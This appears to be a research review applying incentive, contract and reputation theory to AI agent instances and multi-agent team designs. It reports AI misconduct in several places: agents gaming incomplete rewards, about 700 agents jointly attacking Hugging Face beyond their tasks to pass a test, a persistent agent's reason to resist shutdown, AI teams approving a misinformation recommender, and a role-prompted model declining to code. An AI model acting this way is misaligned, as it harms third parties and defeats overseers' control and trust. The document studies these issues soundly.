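| An outcome the model ranked high instead of one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| An added appeal to perform well | 76.8% |
| A harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

A preferred outcome made no reliable difference, but telling the model to do well made a large one. Length may explain part of that difference, since these appeals produced longer texts on three of the four tasks and the panel tended to prefer longer texts.

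The last row shows that models sometimes respond to consequences described in a prompt. They wrote worse texts when success would have funded something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the effect may come from that training rather than from anything like a wage.

These tests appear to conflict with Malenfant's game, where changing a number in the prompt changed what three models did. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) suggests an explanation. Across its six tasks, incentives had little effect when they only restated a goal the agent already had. It concludes that shaping an agent's behavior requires changing the reward signal or the structure of the task. The payoffs in Malenfant's game determine which choice is best, whereas a tip for adding three numbers doesn't change their sum. A manager of instances should therefore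 expect more from a precise description of good work than from a bonus.

### From incomplete contracts to incomplete rewards

The reply to these experiments is that we should look for incentives in training, not in prompts. In reinforcement learning, a developer's program scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The instance that received the score gets nothing from it, and its context may have ended before the weights change. Training can still produce a model that acts as if it wanted the reward, or one that has only acquired the behaviors that were rewarded.

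Developers then face a problem that economists know from contracts. Oliver Hart's work, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022) describes it, starts from the fact that no contract can cover every contingency, so it matters a great deal who has the right to decide when the contract doesn't settle a question. Hadfield and Koh apply this idea to AI, citing a 2019 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield. A reward, like a contract, leaves cases out, so even if a model is good at optimizing, its designer cannot be sure what it is optimizing.

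Suppose a developer trains a model to handle complaints and rewards it for each one it closes. The developer didn't think to penalize refunds to people who never bought anything, so the model can earn rewards by granting them. An employee with the same bonus might also exploit this gap, but loyalty or fear of dismissal might stop them. The model may be just as able to predict that the shop would object, but training still reinforces whatever behavior scored well.

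Malenfant's game contains a small example. In its standard version, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, though the original prompts didn't mention this. An optimizer rewrote the prompts for the model Muse Spark 1.1 to raise the game's score, and team success rose from 22.2% to 100%. But the agents almost stopped finding out facts for each other, with payments falling from 51.1% to 0.3% of opportunities. All three optimized prompts instructed them to treat the highest-value option as unsafe and take the next highest. When Malenfant made the lowest-value option unsafe instead, these teams never succeeded, while teams with the original prompt always did. The optimizer changed prompts rather than weights, but the score was incomplete in the same way, because it rewarded correct choices however the agents arrived at them.

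A flaw trained into a model's weights is present in every copy. When a human firm designs a bonus badly, some employees exploit it, others don't notice, and a few complain to the manager. Copies could all respond the same way, so the firm might get no warning from inside. The flaw can also affect behavior far from the original task. Hadfield and Koh mention a model that was trained to write insecure code and then suggested that a user who had trouble with a spouse hire an assassin.

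Some of agency theory's other advice still applies. Kaltenpoth and Müller (2025), in *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models*, distinguish what a principal cannot know about a worker before hiring from what it cannot see afterwards. A company can deal with the first by testing a model before adopting it, and with the second by checking its output. Hart's question about who decides is also useful. The shop can require a person to approve any refund that its instructions don't cover, which limits the damage even if the reward was wrong.

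### Cooperation against the principal

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that cooperation among instances does not guarantee loyalty. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents on a shared message board joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They worked together to get a passing score anyway, which led to the unauthorized attack.

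The agents cooperated remarkably well compared with the team in Holmström's model, whose members have an incentive to free ride. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of them on. Some risked their own tasks in experiments to produce information for the group. As a result, the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks, so a little more free riding would have been better for OpenAI.

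The incident doesn't show that copies are naturally loyal to each other. The agents ran on several models, and most were looking for a way to pass that would work for all of them. Some of those that took risks for the group believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they may have had little to lose. METR also describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. The records were so long that METR's investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

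An incomplete reward is a plausible cause, since the agents pursued a passing score at the expense of what the test was for, but nobody has established that it was the cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior. Either way, paying these agents more for good teamwork would have been the wrong remedy.

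### Where pay still changes behavior

Incentive theory applies with much less adjustment to companies that run agents for others, because the worker in Holmström's sense is then a business that wants money and pays for its own effort. Suppose the web shop hires an outside provider whose agents handle its disputed payments. The provider chooses the model and how many tokens to spend, and the shop sees only the result. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) points out that a provider paid by the token gains from long-winded answers and needless reasoning. The provider can also secretly use a cheaper model.

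Sreenivas and Larson study a contract that gives the provider a share a of the value of the work. They assume that more tokens improve the result by less and less. Let τ be the smallest share at which the provider would spend any tokens at all. With a given model, it then pays the provider to deliver a fraction 1 − τ/a of the best quality that model can reach, and the shop keeps

(1 − a)(1 − τ/a)

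of the value of that best quality. This is largest when a = √τ. If τ is 0.04, the shop should offer 20%. It then gets 80% of the possible quality and keeps 64% of the possible value. Offering 40% would raise quality to 90% but leave the shop with only 54%. The exception is when a larger share persuades the provider to switch to a better model, which can make the higher price worthwhile.

In experiments based on open models' accuracy on math and general-knowledge questions, simple learning programs played the shop and the provider, and their behavior settled close to these predictions. That supports the reasoning behind the contract, but real providers could behave differently. The shop also has to measure the quality of the work before paying for it, which is much easier for a math problem with a known answer than for a disputed payment.

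## Who can be trusted or held to account when no worker persists

When the web shop can't measure a provider's work before paying for it, it may have to trust the provider, as people trust a mechanic they have used for years. Economists explain much of this trust by the future business the mechanic would lose by cheating a regular customer.

### Trust that depends on a next round

The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the shop and the provider can each cooperate or cheat. Each gets R = 3 if both cooperate and P = 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets T = 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, each side scores more by cheating, whatever the other does.

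Now suppose the game continues, and each side cooperates until the other cheats, then never cooperates again. The discount factor δ is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. It is lower if the players are impatient or the relationship may end soon. Cooperating forever is worth R/(1 − δ), while cheating now is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation therefore holds if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

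| Discount factor | Value of cooperating | Value of cheating now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 9 |

An instance that ends with its task has no later round, so its discount factor is zero and it has no reason to cooperate under the repeated-game model. But that model assumes a player who wants the payoffs, and promised rewards had little effect in most of the experiments on pay. An instance may still work honestly because training made that likely. The shop is then relying on what it knows about the AI model, and can't make the instance more careful by threatening to take its business elsewhere.

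### Giving an agent a future

An operator could also let the agent persist. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) considers personal agents that keep an account, a mailbox and a memory. It treats the discount factor as a property of the software around the model, which the operator can design. In this scheme, a ledger records how long and how well the agent has served, and an agent with a good record gets more compute and wider permissions. Resetting the agent's identity and memory reduces its discount factor to zero.

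Let u_H be the agent's expected gain per period from careful work and u_L its gain from careless work. If careless work pays more in the short run, Su's condition for careful work is

δ ≥ (u_L − u_H)/u_L

Better checking can replace a lasting relationship as a reason to work carefully. Suppose a success earns a bonus of 10 credits. Careful work succeeds 80% of the time and costs 2.5 credits of effort, while careless work succeeds 60% of the time and costs 1. If the strength of the checks is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the expected bonus shrinks to 40% of its full value. Careful work then yields 0.7 credits and careless work 1.4, so the agent has reason to work carefully only if its discount factor is at least 0.5. At a strength of 0.8, careful work yields 3.9 and careless work 3.8, so the agent has reason to work carefully even if it gives future rewards no weight.

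The formula assumes that careless work always ends the bonus and careful work never does. But in the contract Su describes, the bonus ends after a verified failure, which can happen despite careful work and often doesn't happen after careless work. So the agent would need to be more patient than the formula suggests.

Su's tests don't yet show that continuity matters. In a simulation, removing the rewards for long service changed the value earned per unit of cost by only 0.1%, because the other incentives already made effort worthwhile. Su also ran 240 trials with real models, but did not vary continuity. Half of the prompts included a warning that the agent's bonus and "continued employment" depended on success. With the standard setup, the success rate was 86.7% with the warning and 90.0% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

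Su also acknowledges that an agent that benefits from continuing has a reason to resist being shut down. Su's remedies include making it easy for the owner to reset the agent, but an agent that expects a reset at any moment has less of a future to protect.

### A name that outlasts its workers

Tadelis (2001), in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, notes that a human worker's incentive to protect a reputation disappears as retirement approaches. An instance with a single task is always in the same position as a worker about to retire.

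In *Corporate culture and economic theory*, first published in English in 1990, the economist David Kreps proposed that the reputation can belong to the firm's name instead. *A Retrospective* (Itoh, 2016) explains that the firm in this theory is an intangible name under which a series of short-lived employers make decisions. Each employer has an interest in keeping the name's reputation good.

Suppose each owner of the web shop runs it for one year and then sells it. An owner with a trusted name earns 3 by being honest or 5 by cheating, and an owner with a ruined name earns 1. A good name is therefore worth 2 a year, and a buyer who expects it to stay good would pay 2/(1 − δ) for it. By cheating, the owner gains 2 now but can't sell the good name next year. Honesty pays if

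δ × 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 2

which again gives δ ≥ 0.5. Owners who stay for one year thus have the same reason to be honest as an owner who stays forever.

A name protects people only if they can tell when someone has abused it. Because contracts can't cover every case, Kreps thought firms needed known principles by which employees could judge whether they had been treated fairly. He called these principles, and the way a firm communicates them, corporate culture. A developer's published rules for its model could similarly help customers know what to expect in cases nobody foresaw.

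Unlike Kreps's owners, an instance can't profit from selling a good name, so the incentive has to work on a person or company behind it. Four names could carry the reputation:

| Name | Who loses if it goes bad | Why its record can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer, if customers choose by version | The same version may behave differently with other prompts and tools |
| Developer | The developer | The record mixes many models and products |
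| Deployer, the company that runs the agent | The deployer | The company can change models without telling its customers |
| User account | The account holder, if a new account is costly | The holder can let a different agent use it |

The most useful name for the web shop's customers is the shop's own. The shop chose the model, gave it access to payments and decided how to check its work, and the shop loses sales if customers stop trusting it. A shop choosing a model can learn more from the model version's record, if that record comes from similar work.

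### When an update makes the record misleading

A person's past conduct predicts their future conduct because people usually change slowly, but a developer or deployer can replace the model behind an agent overnight while keeping the agent's name, account and memory.

Suppose the shop's refund agent has handled 10,000 cases with an error rate of 1%. An update raises the error rate to 5%, and the agent handles another 500 cases. Its record is now 125 errors in 10,500 cases, or 1.2%. A customer who checked this record would see almost no change, although the agent is now five times as likely to make a mistake.

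In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. On the same questions about whether numbers were prime, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. A customer who knew the product only as "GPT-4" would have had a good track record for a service that had since changed.

Su proposes a measure that could help. The operator gives the agent the same test cases before and after a change and compares how often it chooses each action. If the old version approved 70% of refunds, escalated 20% and refused 10%, and the new one approves 50%, escalates 20% and refuses 30%, the two distributions differ by 20 percentage points. That difference is a reason for the operator not to rely on the old record, though it doesn't show which version is better. A sensible reputation system would start a new record for each model version and show the old one separately.

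### When new names cost nothing

A bad reputation also loses its force if its owner can take another name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied this problem among people on the internet, where someone could cheat, abandon the account and return as a newcomer. Communities therefore have to distrust newcomers, even though most of them may be honest.

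Suppose that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma the discount factor is 0.9, cheating brings an immediate gain of 2, and newcomers earn 1 instead of 3 in each round of a trial period. If the trial lasts one round, a cheater who comes back under a new name loses 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, which is less than the gain, so cheating is worthwhile. A two-round trial raises the loss to 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42, which is enough to deter cheating, but every honest newcomer also has to go through the two bad rounds. Friedman and Resnick considered charging for new names, or having a trusted intermediary issue each person only one.

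New names are even easier for agents to get. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) write in *How to Count AIs* that starting a new instance is "millions of times easier" than stealing a human identity or creating a company. They give no calculation, but it is almost certainly easier. They also note that anyone who might be liable for an agent's actions has a reason to make those actions hard to trace.

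An operator can also use many names at once, which is called a Sybil attack. John Douceur argued in 2002 that such attacks are practically always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities. For example, a dishonest voucher seller could run fifty instances that pose as satisfied customers. The marketplace could require all reviewers to solve computing puzzles at the same time, but a seller with enough computing power could solve all fifty. Tying each reviewer to a real purchase or a verified person would be a better defense, because copying an instance doesn't create another purchase or person.

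### Identifiers and records

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance, such as a single chat session. People who deal with the instance could use the identifier to look up safety certificates or find out whom to contact if something goes wrong. This is a framework rather than a tested system.

Such an identifier can be useful after the instance has ended, because the people responsible for the instance remain. Arbel and colleagues call the link between an AI's action and a responsible human "thin" identity, and compare it to the rules that require banks to know their customers. Without that link, an identifier would be just another easily replaced name.

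Investigators also need a record of what the instance did. In Zhu's design, a log that no agent can edit remains after the temporary workers are gone. It records who acted, on which task, with what permission and under which version of the rules. Zhu also separates powers so that the agents that do the work can't approve it, and the agents that supervise it can stop a task but can't replace the result. A shared password could still let an agent act outside the system without leaving a record. Zhu doesn't claim that the design outperforms others.

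A company that passes work to an outside agent may remain responsible for the result. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, distinguish the interface boundary, where users start and direct the work, from the accountability boundary, where evidence, review and responsibility lie. Moving the interface boundary doesn't necessarily move the accountability boundary. They expect firms to hand over work if its results are easy to check and a supplier can take responsibility for them. If either condition fails, they expect the responsible party to keep control of the evidence and approval.

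The web shop could therefore let an outside agent read addresses from invoices, but would keep control over approving its annual accounts. Hydari and Muzaffar also warn of "rule debt", which builds up when companies put decision rules into prompts that nobody owns, tests or compares with official policy. Even one forgotten line allowing refunds without a receipt would create rule debt. Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate the theory's seven propositions with cases such as audits and legal work, but don't test them.

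Arbel and colleagues argue that holding humans liable won't be enough, because the owner may be bankrupt, out of reach or unable to foresee what an agent will do. They want "thick" identity, which means dividing AI systems into lasting units with stable goals, so that a penalty can influence the unit that caused the harm. They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It would hold money and computing power, and each official action would need the company's digital certificate. AI managers would have a reason to share the certificate only with instances that pursue the same goals, and badly managed A-corps would eventually run out of money.

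The A-corp resembles Kreps's firm because in both, short-lived workers act in the name of a lasting entity that has something to lose. But a fine changes an instance's behavior only if the instance acts to protect the A-corp's resources. Arbel and colleagues expect incentives and competition to make instances do this. The experiments on promised pay give some reason to doubt it, and nobody has yet shown that a group of instances would respond to fines this way.

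### One mistake by a fork

Suppose an instance reading the shop's payment code wrongly concludes that its open connection is to a test database. The orchestrator forks it. One branch writes a repair. The other runs payment tests that charge 300 real customers $80 each, or $24,000 in total, and then its task ends.

A human firm disciplines an employee to make them more careful next time. Here the operator can correct the notes, require approval for live payments or report the case to the developer for use in training. A firm would hardly discipline an innocent colleague for sharing an assumption, but the operator has to correct every copy made after the mistake, including the other branch, which has the same false belief in its context even though it has charged nobody.

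Dismissing the fork achieves nothing if it has already ended. Another fork from the same saved context could make the same charges, so the shop should stop using that context and withdraw its access to real payments. The shop can also change its model or provider, which is closer to firing a contractor. Switching would affect all the jobs the model does well, so it makes sense only if the fault is likely to recur elsewhere.

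If someone has kept the transcript, the operator can still get an explanation by resuming the fork or giving the transcript to a new instance, but either may produce a plausible account that isn't the real cause. The log is better evidence of which database the test used and who allowed the connection. Hydari and Muzaffar cite Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. After the wrong charges, explaining the conduct and facing the consequences fall to different parties. The shop can suffer consequences but may not know what happened unless it kept the log, and an instance that answers questions about the transcript has nothing to lose.

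Compensation has to come from someone who owns money. The shop should return the $24,000 in any case, because it had no right to the money. Customers may also have paid overdraft fees, and the shop may want the provider to cover part of the cost. Those claims depend on the contracts, who was careless and where the case is heard.

Current law places liability on people and companies, not on instances. Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026,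 and covers injury, property damage and data loss. It doesn't cover purely financial losses such as the overdraft fees, so those customers would have to rely on other law.

Arbel and colleagues describe how ordinary agency law can make both an employer and an employee liable for the employee's wrongdoing. When a model instance does the work, there is no employee to sue. An injured customer can only pursue the people and companies behind the instance, and needs a record that connects them to what it did.

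## Whether org-chart designs help or mislead in practice

After a failure, an org chart can help an investigator find which part of an agent system did the work. But developers usually adopt one because they expect the agents to produce better results, and researchers can test that expectation.

### What a fair test needs

Suppose the web shop gives its voucher project to a team of instances acting as product manager, architect, engineer and tester, and the team writes better code than a single instance. The job titles may not have contributed. The team probably used several times as many tokens, each member started with a fresh context, and the tester ran the code. A fair test would give the single instance the same token budget and the same tests, then vary the remaining differences one at a time.

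*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources to track: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, waiting time, separate attempts, and calls to outside tools and verifiers. Two designs rarely match on all six, so researchers should choose which ones to match before seeing the results. To show that teamwork helps, a team must beat a baseline that used at least as much of those resources. If a baseline does equally well using no more of them than the team did, the comparison shows that teamwork didn't help.

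The choice of baseline matters a great deal. In an audit of nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a model that answered once. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times. Results from a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues, averaged over 14 combinations of model and test, show how this happens:

| Method | Average accuracy |
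|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% |
| Majority vote over five answers | 74.7% |
| Debate among five agents | 71.5% |

The vote uses the five answers the agents wrote before debating. The debate therefore took more compute than the vote and lowered accuracy by about three points, although it still looks like an improvement over a single answer.

The extra cost can be large. If K agents debate for T rounds and read each other's latest messages, they use as many tokens as

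KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers, where r is the share of an answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, one debate costs as much as 20 answers.

Discussion can lower accuracy when agents are already good, because few wrong answers are left to correct. Suppose each round corrects 30% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones. If 80% of the answers start out right, the round corrects 6% of all answers and spoils 8%. At these rates, discussion lowers accuracy whenever more than 75% of the answers start out right.

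### The anthropomorphic trap

*Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (Wang et al.) objects to company roles for a different reason. It argues that human hierarchies work only because their members share a history, and that without that history a chain of roles becomes a "phantom bureaucracy".

For example, the web shop might ask for vouchers "for our regulars". The product manager instance doesn't know what that means, so it invents a loyalty scheme with gold and silver members. The engineer builds the scheme correctly, and the tester confirms that the code matches the specification. A human engineer might have remembered that the shop abandoned such a scheme last year and asked about it. None of the instances has that memory, so none of them questions the mistaken specification.

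Wang and colleagues also consider the handoffs wasteful. The engineer has to compress what it has worked out into ordinary sentences, and the tester has to reconstruct it from them.

They would coordinate agents through the code repository instead. When an agent adds a temporary patch, for instance, the repository would give it a weight that fades over time:

M_t = M₀e^(−λt)

If λ is 0.1 per day, about 5% of the weight remains after 30 days, and a later agent can infer from this that it can probably remove the patch. λ would depend on the data, so that the weight fades once the original problem stops appearing. Each module would also have a risk score, which rises with the number of modules that depend on it and how often it changes. Agents would prefer to change modules with low scores. A third signal would keep them from combining code with incompatible purposes.

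These rules could fail in predictable ways. A patch for a fault that appears only when the clocks change would look obsolete for months. The double charge started in the database code, which much of the shop depends on, so an agent that avoids risky modules might leave the fault there and add a workaround to the checkout page.

The paper's argument is conceptual, with no experiments, and its main example is an imagined weather-observation system that agents maintain for a century. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such soft signals aren't safe enough for medical devices or financial records, and that people might no longer understand the resulting software.

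The shop could also fix the phantom bureaucracy more simply, by sharing its record of past decisions with every role and having the tester check the code against the customer's original request. The argument is therefore stronger against handoffs that omit the history than against job titles.

### Teams and single agents on similar budgets

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of team structure. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team: independent agents, equal peers who debate, an orchestrator with helpers, and a hybrid in which the helpers can also talk to each other. The test covered six sets of tasks and up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 configurations, all with the same tools and prompts.

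| Task | Single agent | Team with an orchestrator | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% (orchestrator) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% (peers) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% (peers) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% (independent) |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

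The orchestrator helped greatly with financial analysis, where separate agents could study regulatory news, company filings and operations. In Minecraft, one agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the item in three steps, but the team unnecessarily assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory. Averaged over all tasks and teams, the relative change from using a team was −0.3%.

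Kim and colleagues matched the teams and the single agent on maximum steps, but they report that the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. The extra computing may explain some of the teams' gain in financial analysis, though it makes their losses elsewhere more striking. The independent teams were also weaker than they had to be, because the program joined the agents' answers together without taking a vote.

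The study's best-known rule is that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Office tasks are an exception, since peer agents improved on a single agent that already scored 62.9%. The exact threshold is also doubtful because the researchers calculated it using an estimated effect of team size that they could not distinguish from zero. Their full model predicted the best design for 87% of held-out configurations, so it is more useful for choosing a design than the 45% figure.

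Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, while the teams' task failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) matched the reasoning tokens of single agents and teams more strictly, using questions that required linking several facts. One of their five team designs had a Solver, a Fact Extractor, a Skeptic and a Second Solver, and another instance combined their outputs. With 500 reasoning tokens, this team averaged 36.5% and the single agent 39.0%. With only 100 tokens, the team averaged 36.3% and the single agent 29.0%, but that was too few tokens for either to reason usefully. At every budget above 100 tokens,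 the single agent was the best design or statistically tied with the best.

Their explanation comes from information theory. If Y is the right answer, C the full context and M a message written from it, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the text it came from. A team can still do better if a single agent uses its long context badly, which is Simon's argument for organizations in another form. Budgets for Google's models were hard to control, though, and Tran and Kiela tested only question answering, where a team has no separate pieces of work to finish in parallel.

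Zarov and colleagues tested Avalon-M1, the model trained to work as a small company, on longer tasks. They compared a company of up to eight hires with a single agent that had to write as many tokens as the company, and with eight separate agents whose answers another instance chose from.

| Test | One agent | Company | One agent, same tokens | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
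| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Command-line tasks | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

Where the company beat a single agent, letting the single agent work longer, until it had used as many tokens as the company, produced about four fifths of the gain. The company's clearest advantage was speed. It reached similar scores in an estimated one third or so of the time the longer-working agent needed, assuming fixed processing speeds.

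Two other models, which had not trained in this company structure, each did worse in it than as single agents on 12 of 16 tests. They may have had trouble with unfamiliar tools rather than with teamwork. Either way, a developer who puts a model without that training into a similar structure shouldn't expect Avalon-M1's results. Avalon-M1's developer ran these evaluations itself.

More hires did not always help Avalon-M1, whose proof scores peaked at 45.2% with four. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) similarly reports that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, though token use does not measure quality.

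### What a job title adds

A tester in an agent team usually has a title, instructions about what to check, a separate context and permission to run code. Studies of role prompts come closer to testing the effect of the title alone, and their results are mixed. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) cites accuracy gains of 10% to 60% from role-playing on some tasks, and losses of up to 30% from irrelevant personal details. *mimeo* (2026) describes a study in which role prompts made answers read as more expert but less clear. Role prompts worked best for advice and in fields such as medicine and psychology, while plain prompts did better in technology, science, finance and law.

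*The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) reports a controlled programming test with a main analysis fixed in advance. Role prompts did not improve code on tasks that leading models already solved. One model given the role of a librarian hedged and declined to write code, although nothing in its prompt told it to. That finding is exploratory, but it suggests that a model given a job title may imitate traits the developer never intended.

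The form of the output may limit the damage an org-chart design does. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) gave agents different personalities rather than different jobs. Their messages changed a great deal. Their code stayed about as good as before, but their research ideas and negotiations became much worse. Code has to follow a strict format, which may keep odd behavior in the messages from making it worse.

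None of these studies tested titles in a complete company pipeline, which would mean replacing them with numbered steps and changing nothing else.

### More effective but less aligned

A team of agents can also do its job better than a single agent while behaving less ethically. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethical rules. In ten of them, a consultancy had to write a proposal for a client. The researchers based these ten tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies, including a lender accused of discrimination. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

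Graders scored the proposals for business value and for how closely they followed Anthropic's published rules for its models. The software tasks had direct measures. The recommender's business score came from article views, and its ethics score came from how much misinformation it recommended. The hospital system's scores came from cost and missed cases. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the table shows the team's score minus the single agent's.

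| Task | Business, Claude Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Claude Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

Single agents refused harmful requests more often, but this explained only about 22% of the ethics gap in the consultancy tasks. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also scored the teams' proposals 0.38 to 0.72 lower on ethics.

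The records suggest two causes. First, managers split the work into narrow jobs, and instances that prepared financial projections or searched the web rarely considered the ethics of the whole plan. Second, objections had little effect. In the consultancy, other agents ignored those who raised concerns and then stopped emailing them. In the software team, reviewers often ran existing tests and approved the work. One reviewer approved a recommender that maximized misinformation, although it had written a more balanced one itself.

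A wider search may have contributed. No solution to the software tasks could do well on both measures, so a team that tried more approaches was more likely to find profitable but harmful ones. The job titles are a less likely cause, because the single consultant also received the list of roles and had to simulate a discussion among them.

Shen and colleagues also varied the structure of 90 consultancies and found that the gap did not depend strongly on whether they were hierarchical or flat. The risk therefore appears to come from dividing work rather than from hierarchy. The gap also varied by model. It nearly closed in two of the three settings with Claude Opus 4.5, and they found no general gap with the GPT models they tested. Adding reviewers did not close it for Opus 4.1, so an operator would do better to repeat the ethical limits in every assignment and check the final product against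 them.

### What builders kept and dropped

Anthropic's 2025 research system has a lead agent that divides a question among helpers, which search in parallel, and a separate agent that adds citations. Anthropic reported that this team scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on an internal test. But it said that such teams use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and that token use explained most of the variation in performance on a web-research test. The 90.2% gain is therefore poor evidence that the lead-and-helper structure itself improves performance.

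Gas Town, which the programmer Steve Yegge released in 2026, looks more like a company. A Mayor hands out work, a Witness looks for stuck workers, and a Refinery merges finished code. But disposable sessions fill these roles. The assignments are in files under version control, so a new session can take over where the last one stopped.

| System | Kept from companies | Dropped or replaced |
|---|---|---|
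| Anthropic's research system | A lead who delegates, and a separate job for citations | Permanent staff |
| Cursor's coding agents | Planners, workers and a judge | The integrator, and coordination between workers |
| Gas Town | Named positions and a chain of supervision | Workers who stay in their positions |
| Carlini's compiler team | Notes for successors | Managers and direct messages |

Three of the four designs separate assigning work from doing it, and none relies on a worker's memory or career. The evidence, however, comes from builders' reports without controls. Carlini's team built a working compiler without managers, but the job had unusually good tests, and nobody has run it with Gas Town's roles for comparison.

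### Designs, warnings and explanations

Org charts offer designs worth testing, such as separating planning from execution, but they don't show when those designs will help. The orchestrator that nearly doubled the score in financial analysis halved it in Minecraft, because the work there was harder to divide. A developer should therefore start with a single agent. Xian and colleagues, who favor organizational principles, suggest comparing designs that differ by one agent to see whether the extra agent is worth adding.

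Organizational experience is more useful for predicting failures. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues studied records of failed agent teams and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor specifications, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking. Kim and colleagues cite an agreement score of 0.88 for the classification, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A manager would recognize all three groups, as well as the ignored objections in Shen and colleagues' consultancies. But a list of failures doesn't show that teams fail more often than single agents, which can also misread a specification or stop too early. And a manager's experience is little help in anticipating copies that all make the same mistake.

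Org charts may also help people understand a system. Wang and colleagues accept company roles for this purpose, as long as developers don't assume that the structure people see is also the best one for the machines. But a chart can mislead people. The unused accountability tag in Chen and colleagues' voting teams would have done so, as would a chart that listed the approval of the misinformation recommender as a review. Researchers could test whether titles help or mislead by giving supervisors the same log of a failed project, with job titles for half of them and numbered steps for the rest, and measuring how quickly each group finds the fault.
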